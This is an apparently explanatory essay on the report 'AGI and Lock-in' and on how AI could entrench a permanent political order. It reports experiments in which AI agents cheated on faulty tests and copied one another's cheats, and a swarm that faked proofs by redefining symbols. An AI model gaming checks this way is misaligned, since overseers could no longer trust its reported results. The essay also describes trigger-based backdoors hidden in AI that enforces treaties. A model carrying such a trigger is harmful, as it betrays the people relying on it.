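# Preventing disruption of a locked-in order in the report "AGI and Lock-in"

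## What does the report claim, and what conditions does it set?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long a political order and its values could last once machines can do all the work people do now. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to keep an institution, and the values it serves, stable for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Parts of the text began as an unfinished draft by Riedel at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Finnveden, the lead author, did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that has since closed, and Shulman supplied many of the ideas. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, released a web version in October 2023.

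"AGI and Lock-in" argues that many features of society could become permanent, that they could settle into many different forms, and that early events would then determine which. It rejects the familiar views that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, that evolution will drive all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, that moral reflection will lead it to some single higher goal, and that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years. Its main claim is mostly about feasibility. The report spends only a few pages on whether anyone would want such an order, and it presents both sides of whether one would be good. Permanent bad values could amount to an existential catastrophe, but basic rights might need some of the same mechanisms to survive.

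### What the terms mean

"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. Its argument does not rely on superintelligence. The report does not claim that a highly stable institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilizing characteristics could take longer to develop. It considers what well-resourced actors could reasonably develop if they chose to invest in stability, not everything that physics allows.

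An order is stable, roughly, if it very probably persists. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. In global value lock-in, every powerful actor comes to hold values from a much-reduced range, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will later adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, so an order that survives for a billion years, until it meets an alien civilization, still counts.

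In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization are almost impossible to change. "AGI and Lock-in" avoids this definition because it raises the question of who could make the change. If engineers design an AI system to dislike a certain reform, for example, it is unclear whether the system is unable to carry out the reform or only unwilling. The report's own definition doesn't depend on the answer. However, the report acknowledges that its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled outlook of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the report's definition the best he knows. He adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds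 of lasting influence, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable".

### Storage, loyalty and defence

The main claim consists of three assertions, all conditional on AGI. The first is that it will be possible to preserve detailed values without losing any information. Writing does this badly, since nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology raises. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had learned from the founders, over a long time, how to interpret their wishes in edge cases. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority, and the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the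 majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. Error correction can also protect computation. It increases a job of *w* operations to a number proportional to *w* log *w*, which remains manageable even for a huge *w*.

The report also claims that AI-based institutions could pursue the stored values competently and faithfully until an outside force stops them or the values themselves call for a stop. This requires progress on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version. Its AI systems need not be smarter than people, and their values need only be close enough to the founders'. The systems can also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could forbid competition.

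The remaining problem is value drift, an unintended change in goals over time. Error correction guards a record against damage, but it doesn't stop a system's goals from changing when it learns something new and processes it correctly. "AGI and Lock-in" therefore proposes starting fresh copies of the original system for important judgments, having trusted systems supervise those that have learned a great deal, and taking majority votes among copies with different histories. A very cautious institution could also keep its systems away from any argument that destabilized them, even if that meant halting philosophy.

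Finally, "AGI and Lock-in" asserts that if the great majority of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could go on pursuing its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The claim about defence assumes faithful storage and loyal AI. Without faithful storage, the defenders in the millionth year would have no reliable record of what they were supposed to defend. Disloyalty would be worse, because the defenders are AI systems in command of the weapons, and if their goals drifted they would be a greater danger to their masters than most of their masters' enemies. Some past regimes fell because their own soldiers or security forces turned on them or stood aside. "AGI and Lock-in" answers this with loyal AI, so its argument about defence only has to deal with revolts that could succeed against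 consistently loyal forces.

### Agreement or dominance

The authors give the defence two different starting points. In their opening statement of the claim, most of the world's powers agree to create the institution and arm it. In the detailed argument the agreement has dropped out. There an institution already has uncontested dominance, at least for the time being, and the question is whether it could hold on to it. They call an institution dominant if it

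- has uncontested military and economic dominance,
- can produce any number of stably aligned agents, meaning AI systems that pursue its goals and keep doing so over time, and
- will try to survive and maintain coercive power for as long as possible.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues earlier, in its discussion of alignment and drift, that the institution would have a supply of loyal agents. It stipulates that the institution wants to keep power, and it simply assumes that the institution is dominant, introducing this assumption with "Let's say".

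The argument in "AGI and Lock-in" concerns how a dominant institution could keep its position, not how it would become dominant. The argument has substance even though it assumes a power that nobody can contest, because leading powers have lost their position before, through quarrels over succession, mutinies and new technologies. The report therefore has to show why an institution with unlimited loyal labour would escape the same fate. On acquiring dominance, the report says it needs to claim only that the world could establish a world government, or something similarly expansive, if a large enough part of it wanted one. It adds that such a government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence up to now is weak evidence about the future.

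### How rivals might bind themselves

Rival powers have good reason to doubt any bargain about the distant future, because whichever grows stronger later can break it. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Groups that disagree about much but would accept a compromise could jointly design AI systems whose goal is that compromise, then arm those systems to enforce it.

MacAskill describes how a single ruling power could lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then either let that AGI run the country or make all military and police machines obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that the working systems still adhere to their original goals, as if a court could ask a constitution's framers what they meant. Two countries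 could do much the same with a treaty, and both might gain by avoiding the waste of economic conflict or war. Each would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries is loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

Testing the behavior of the AI systems that enforce the treaty would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system could behave well in every test and badly only on an input that is hard to produce but easy to recognize, such as the two factors of a very large number. Testers could not find the factors, but a system that received them could check them by multiplying. A country that had planted such a trigger could keep the factors secret until it wanted to use them. To rule this out, inspectors would have to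 examine the system's inner workings.

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. It now focuses mainly on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Part of the reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems,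 as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These teams have full access to the models they study, which their own companies built. A treaty inspector would face a builder with a motive to cheat, and might also have to deal with undeclared machines. These difficulties do not refute a claim about what is feasible in the long run. Finnveden and colleagues expect that many copies of an AGI could analyse a new model component by component. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop highly transparent AI, if it selected its systems partly for transparency and devoted great resources to the analysis. A dominant institution can accept slow, expensive systems for the sake of transparency, but two rivals who have not yet signed a treaty may not be able to, because each fears falling behind the other. The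 treaty route therefore requires excellent verification when it is hardest to get, which looks like the route's weakest point.

### Buying stability in stages

Whoever sets up such an order would not have to make it permanent at the start. "AGI and Lock-in" suggests that a dominant actor might first make the order stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years. Meanwhile, the technology could improve, and the founders could put off deciding exactly what to lock in. Leaders might also have a selfish motive for the first step. AGI could do cognitive work much faster than people, so many wars and shifts of power might happen in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and keep their positions for a natural lifetime might then have to make society far more stable. Once that initial work was done, increasing stability by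 a few more orders of magnitude could take little extra effort.

MacAskill calls the threshold in this process "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they can stay for another 20. During those 20 years they find a way to secure another 40, and so on. With each period twice as long as the last, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years.

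The chance that the whole run succeeds depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next, which the example leaves open. If every stage carries an independent 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of getting through all 17 is about 42 per cent, and it falls towards zero as more stages are added. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each stage, the chance of never failing is about 90 per cent. So besides having longer terms, the leaders must get steadily better at holding power, and quickly enough that the risks add up to a small total.

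Forethought's essay goes further than the 2022 report on likelihood. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, even though the technology for permanent lock-in doesn't exist yet. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas.

### Outgrowing everyone else

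All this still presupposes a government that nobody can challenge. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), explores how a country might reach that position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. At present economies grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, output could buy more machine labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself might rise. Davidson models this with the equation

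*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment then equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies that begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold it has 86 per cent of the total, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold it has 98 per cent.

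Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI could lift the United States above half, noting that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would hurt at first, since no country makes everything it needs, but the loss might not matter much to a country whose economy would soon double every year or faster.

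The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries behind the frontier can copy technologies the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the leader would have to block spies and hackers and stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. It is unclear whether any country would make that effort, though a small group that had seized power might, as might an alliance united against authoritarian rivals.

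A leading country could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep its advantage even after others caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources.

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would go to war to avoid being left behind, so his argument supplies, at most, the economic half of what *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. MacAskill goes further and expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all others, because even a small lead could soon become decisive when capabilities grow this fast. That expectation is open to Davidson's objection that copying would shrink the lead as it formed.

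### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues write that the cases for storage and defence "seem solid". They are less certain about loyalty over time. They know of no particular, credible objection to total stability, but they have no arguments that identify and exclude every possible source of drift. The case for defence assumes an institution that already has dominance and loyal AI, so the argument as a whole can be no stronger than the case for loyalty.

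The authors are most confident that a locked-in order could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could survive that long without economic growth or new technology. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel to outlive the Earth, and would leave time for physical events that nobody can foresee, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. The authors think alien civilizations are the most likely thing to disrupt a locked-in order. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, but the figure they defend as robust is a subjective probability of at least 20 per cent.

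Both judgments are about whether such an order is possible. "AGI and Lock-in" also addresses whether one will come about. It makes the general point that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one over a long enough period. It gives no number for this.

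## Could internal dissent or rival powers on Earth overthrow a dominant institution?

No government has lasted even 10,000 years, which is the most obvious evidence against a permanent order. Finnveden and colleagues respond that four causes of past collapses could each weaken or disappear after AGI: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. They argue that past collapses are not strong evidence that stability is impossible, though they don't claim that their list of causes is complete.

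### Why past regimes fell

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

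A world government would have no foreign rivals. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill writes that several powers could also coexist indefinitely under defence-dominance, when technology makes territory much easier to hold than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, so for this coexistence to last, defenders would have to keep their advantage until there were no important technologies left to invent.

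A leader's death endangers a regime because the successor may have different goals. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. As he wrote in a preview of his chapter for Econlib (2005), the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. But Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

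Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. Caplan describes how policy changed in two regimes whose leaders ruled until they died, while Sandberg's figure is an average over dictators in general. An average gain of four years could mean that one dictator in ten rules for another 40 years and the other nine gain nothing. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places, so it could avoid the succession problem. But if Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for reasons other than old age, and the case for stability depends more on preventing rebellion.

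New technology has changed which values prosper. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when all major technologies exist. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would be safe before then, because a new technology can determine which value system prevails only if the competing systems start out roughly equal. They find it implausible that any invention would favour one set of values so strongly that a powerless faction could overtake a coalition with unlimited loyal AI.

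That leaves rebellion. Loyal machines won't mutiny, so the remaining danger is an uprising that could succeed against them.

### Rebellion against a machine workforce

Rulers have always needed some cooperation from the people they rule, and soldiers or power-station workers can cripple a government by refusing to work. Finnveden and colleagues first argue that a dominant institution could end this dependence by using loyal AI systems to command the military, gather intelligence, and produce the energy and goods it needs. AGI can by definition do each of these jobs at least as well as a person. Governing the whole world would be a huge administrative task, but China already governs close to a fifth of humanity, and a single AI manager could be copied to work in many places at once. If the economy turned out to need market prices, the loyal systems could trade with one another.

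Strikes and civil disobedience would then do the institution no serious harm. The same change would help anyone trying to seize power, since a plotter with loyal machines would not have to persuade an army either. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over.

A dominant institution could in principle rule out attempts to overthrow it by replacing the entire population with loyal AI systems. "AGI and Lock-in" calls this wildly beyond what stability requires. The institution could instead assign a loyal AI to watch each person constantly. The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot takes many steps, and each step is another chance to notice it. If watchers have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each step, a ten-step plot escapes detection about once in a thousand attempts. The institution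 could also learn from any mistake it discovered.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all the watchers share a blind spot, plotters who find it can take all ten steps as safely as one.

AI systems of doubtful loyalty would be harder to monitor than people, because a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable system was doing or why. The institution might therefore need to keep its own AI the most advanced, possibly by banning anything better. It can rely on slow, cautious systems only while it stops everyone else from building faster ones.

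### What a watcher for every person would cost

In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together the eight could perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which Finnveden and colleagues think is probably similar to a human brain or greater. If eight chips can run one watcher, then watching 8 billion people day and night costs

8 × 10⁹ people × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $700 trillion a year.

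That is about seven times world output in 2022. There were also only enough chips for a few million watchers, though manufacturers could make more if there was demand.

The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slow rate, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion, still nearly a fifth of 2022 world output. At the fast rate, it would be about $8 billion, a negligible expense for a world government. To bring the cost down to 1 per cent of 2022 output, the hourly price would have to fall from $10 to about 1.4 cents, which would take about 37 years at the slow rate and less than 12 at the fast one.

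These figures depend on prices continuing to fall, although current chip designs are approaching physical limits. They also depend on a watcher needing about as much computation as a brain. They leave out economic growth, though, and AGI could make the world rich enough to afford even the larger bill.

"AGI and Lock-in" predicts far more AI systems than people by default, so its conclusion about surveillance doesn't really depend on a price estimate. If there were a hundred loyal systems for every person, assigning one to watch each person would take up 1 per cent of them. But if most AI systems are not reliably loyal, they need watching too. With a hundred doubtful systems per person, the institution would need about a hundred times as many watchers. Whether it could maintain surveillance therefore depends more on how many AI systems it can trust than on the price of chips.

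### Weapons, escape and ideas

The institution probably doesn't need a watcher for everyone. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that it might only have to control military capabilities, departures into space and perhaps the spread of some ideas.

An opponent could try to build defences strong enough to hold out against the institution, but this would be very difficult and easy to spot. The alternative is to destroy the institution, and since it would keep copies of everything important around the world, the destruction would have to be worldwide too. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance. "AGI and Lock-in" cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019), which holds that at some level of technology, mass destruction would become so easy that civilization would almost certainly suffer it without much stronger policing and global governance.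 The paper adds that any civilization that wanted to survive would have to deal with such weapons, so the need for surveillance isn't specific to lock-in.

Leaders could therefore have good reasons to build much of what would enable lock-in without wanting lock-in itself. MacAskill makes a similar point about a period of very fast AI progress, when widespread surveillance could protect the public from new bioweapons and also help leaders stay in power.

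The institution might also have to stop people from leaving for space without permission, because they could build a civilization beyond its reach and eventually threaten it. It probably wouldn't need to do this once it had sent out its own colonists and controlled all accessible resources.

A dominant institution seems to have less need to control ideas. Authoritarian regimes censor because they rely on people who might change their minds, whereas an institution that relied on AI could let its subjects think what they liked. "AGI and Lock-in" mentions two exceptions but considers it fairly likely that neither would be a problem. Some arguments might destabilize the institution's own AI systems, and some technologies, such as a form of AI more capable than its own, might threaten its control.

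A locked-in constitution could forbid any violent seizure of power but still guarantee elections. Loyal AI systems would carry out the voters' decisions and stop any coup, including one by a government that had just lost a vote. Finnveden and colleagues think this would probably be possible, but they note that an institution might be unable to keep power, obey its population and avoid interfering with people's beliefs all at once. If some new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of those aims. The founders would have to decide whether voters could abolish the constitution. If they could, its survival would depend on public opinion, and loyal AI would protect it only against attempts by a minority to overthrow it.

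MacAskill expects that a dictator after AGI might not need surveillance. Most new beings would be AI systems that someone had designed, and parents or rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of biological children. A population designed to approve of the regime would never rebel. But the ruler would have to be certain that the design had worked, which is the same alignment problem that arises with AI soldiers. The method also would not work on people who are already alive, and if the same technology ended ageing, they could live for a very long time.

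He also imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of a person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Copies of Stalin might be especially bad at sharing power. This is one reason "AGI and Lock-in" focuses on newly designed AI systems.

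### Do institutions and software drift anyway?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that undying rulers would have unchanging values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response on Overcoming Bias to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a decentralized world of competing immortals. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems even remotely able to produce lock-in, the one in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it.

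The objection to takeover concerns how an institution would become dominant, but the argument about defence assumes it already is. The objection about drift is more relevant because it applies to an institution that has already won. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on immortality alone to answer it. Firms and nations have to work through people whose goals differ from their own, and they can't bring back the people who staffed them a century ago. A dominant institution could reset its AI systems often and have earlier versions check later ones. Software often degrades because the systems around it change, and an institution willing to stagnate could prevent much of that change.

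Brian Tomasik, a writer on the long-term future, gives a more detailed case for drift in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* (2020). He thinks advanced AI could be a society of many interacting parts, with no single statement of its goals. A world government's values would then change with the makeup of the society under it. Goals would also be much easier to edit in a computer than in a brain, so AGI could speed up drift unless there were a vigorous effort to preserve them.

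Tomasik also worries about self-improvement. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which modifies itself a billion times, without proving each change correct, is bound to go wrong eventually. Even if each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that none of the billion changes would do so would be about 37 per cent. Tomasik thinks proving changes correct would be extremely hard for the opaque, learned systems that seem most likely to lead to AGI.

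Hanson and Tomasik both leave room for a dominant institution to preserve its goals better. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson grants that designers might protect an AI's values by keeping them in small, separate modules with spare copies, but he still expects competition and shifts of influence between AIs to cause drift. Dominance would remove much of that competition, along with the pressure to keep self-improving, so an institution that had already developed what it needed to survive could stop long before the billionth modification. Tomasik accepts that a government might be able to edit rebellious impulses out of digital agents, and that constant surveillance by "rebellion-detection programs" might be worthwhile. He still leans towards thinking that goal preservation is pretty hard, but much of his case is about worlds in which nobody could impose it.

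### When every copy fails at once

Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about threats from human opponents is cybersecurity. A hack that would do only local damage in a more divided world might cause worldwide trouble under centralized power. Copies in a thousand cities protect an institution from earthquakes, but if they all run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. To counter deliberately designed computer viruses, Finnveden and colleagues propose stopping anyone from making them. This relies on surveillance, and the systems doing the surveillance run on computers that an attacker could target.

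An insider who hid a second loyalty in the original AI before the institution copied it would be even more dangerous, because the copies in every post would secretly work for that person.

The institution could use systems with several different designs, so that no single flaw affected all of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar for interpreting the institution's goals, with several sources that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. But systems with slightly different values might come into conflict. Majority voting among identical copies doesn't protect against errors they all share. If five copies each have a 1 per cent error rate and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes. That rises to once in 100 if they all make the same mistakes at the same time, and adding more copies that share those mistakes doesn't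 help.

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which was forbidden. In one model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted by the system, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

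Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it was 12 per cent after three rounds.

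A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents went wrong in a similar way. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in a mathematical statement. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The swarm "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24 per cent of the agents raised the alarm or resisted in other ways, but had no means of stopping the others.

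It is less clear how strongly such behavior spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that seem to have picked up bad behavior from a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced only agents already inclined to cheat.

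These were all current models, not the stably aligned systems that Finnveden and colleagues assume, so their failures don't refute the argument. At least one current model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule in every case in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study with a different ordering of models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments are still relevant to how an institution should arrange its safeguards. If its AI systems can read one another's work before they vote, their errors may not be independent, and the vote could be much less reliable than the arithmetic suggests.

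One of Vaid's results supports the proposal in "AGI and Lock-in" to reset systems often. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the difference had disappeared.

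A reset can't remove a flaw that was already in the original. In the comments on the post by Finnveden and colleagues, the researcher Wei Dai imagined a civilization that has locked in the goal of maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilization's AI systems, so the others accept it too. The civilization then spends its resources on something it never meant to pursue, even though no one rebelled.

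Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open question for civilizations that keep thinking about their values. They could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that competent civilizations aiming to be correct would probably succeed. A civilization that cared only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative". It could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that work on technology could be separated from philosophy, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

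## Could natural catastrophes or the spread into space end the order?

Local disasters pose little threat to an institution that keeps spare copies of everything it needs. Suppose it has ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and it replaces a lost site before the next year begins. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Even over a trillion years, the total risk is about 1 in 100 million. Finnveden and colleagues therefore concentrate on natural events that could strike the whole Earth at once.

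### Dust, disease and very large rocks

"AGI and Lock-in" treats asteroid or comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and natural pandemics as the largest natural risks. Impacts and eruptions become global catastrophes mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines don't need crops, and with nuclear power or enough stored energy to last several years, they could keep working without sunlight.

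A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface into magma, but objects much larger than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs are significantly rarer. That asteroid, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere. Finnveden and colleagues add that future technology would probably make asteroids easy to detect and deflect.

A biological pandemic would not infect AI systems, and an institution run by AI would not depend on the people who fell ill. A computer virus could in principle arise by accident, as biological viruses did, but biological evolution relies on copying errors, which digital error correction could almost eliminate. AI systems would still diverge through their experiences, so the institution would need supervision and frequent resets to catch any fault that spread, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

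The institution's survival may not be enough for its founders. If they had locked in a constitution to protect human beings, a volcanic winter that killed everyone would defeat its purpose, even if the machines continued to maintain it. Such an order would have to store food and prevent pandemics as well as back up its software.

### How small risks accumulate

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, counting both human extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. That is small for one century, but a million years contains 10,000 centuries. If the risk per century is *p* and each century is independent, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

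(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000, the answer is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent.

| Time span | Chance of survival at 1 in 10,000 per century | Risk per century needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 37% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.005% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion years | effectively zero | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 trillion years | effectively zero | about 1 in 100 billion |

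To last a million years, an institution would therefore have to be about ten times safer than Ord estimates humanity to be. That looks achievable, since pandemics would not threaten it and it could survive the loss of sunlight. To last a trillion years, it would have to be about ten million times safer, and nobody knows the physical hazards well enough to confirm that level of safety.

Ord's estimate is also a poor guide for an institution that relies on machines, because a catastrophe could end the institution's dominance without ending civilization. If it destroyed most of the loyal machines and the surveillance network, the institution's opponents might recover as quickly as the institution did. Some hazards that barely affect people on the ground also pose a serious threat to electronics.

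### A test case: extreme solar storms

The Sun occasionally releases a burst of high-energy particles far stronger than any that modern instruments have recorded. These bursts create radioactive isotopes in the atmosphere, which tree rings and ice cores preserve. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven confirmed events and two candidates over the past 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. Dalla, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events*, estimate that they occur about once every few thousand years.

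Ancient societies didn't notice these events because the Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere protect people on the ground. Vasilyev and colleagues warn that such an event today could instantly destroy the world's spacecraft, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. Dalla and colleagues note that solar particles can also disrupt aircraft electronics and high-frequency radio. People in deep space could receive lethal doses of radiation.

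At one event every 1,500 years, an order would face about 670 in a million years. To have a 90 per cent chance of outlasting them all, it would have to keep the chance of each one being fatal below about 1 in 6,000. Some would come at bad times, because the Earth's magnetic field weakens several times in a million years, each time for a few millennia, which is long enough for several extreme events.

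The Sun might also produce superflares, which release far more energy than any solar flare on record. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) reports 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of the 56,450 stars observed. Other estimates for similar stars are as low as one every 6,000 years, and it is unclear whether the Sun can produce them. If it produced one every century, there would have been about 150 in the roughly 15,000 years for which only nine particle events are known or suspected, so most superflares would have to occur without leaving evidence of a particle event.

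None of this looks fatal to a well-prepared institution, which could shield its computers and keep spare satellites on the ground. But having a thousand satellites in similar orbits gives little protection against a solar storm, and an institution that relied on them for surveillance would lose some of that surveillance until it replaced them.

### Why stagnation has a deadline

The Sun's evolution will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, however many copies the institution keeps there. Plants, animals and all other eukaryotic life will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years, and the Sun is likely to engulf the planet in 7 to 8 billion. Machines might outlast eukaryotic life, but to survive the Earth's engulfment they would have to leave or carry out engineering on an astronomical scale.

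The easiest way to prevent value drift is to stop all change, because an institution that never encounters a new situation never has to decide how its old values apply to one. But if it stops too early, it may lack the technology to escape a natural catastrophe by leaving Earth. "AGI and Lock-in" acknowledges this risk.

The institution could avoid the problem by developing space travel before stagnating, but it would have to keep its values stable during the research. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is unlikely to cause drift, though Wei Dai's doubt about separating technology from philosophy applies here. The institution would not need to hurry, since millions of years are more than enough to reach other solar systems.

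### Can distant colonies keep the same values?

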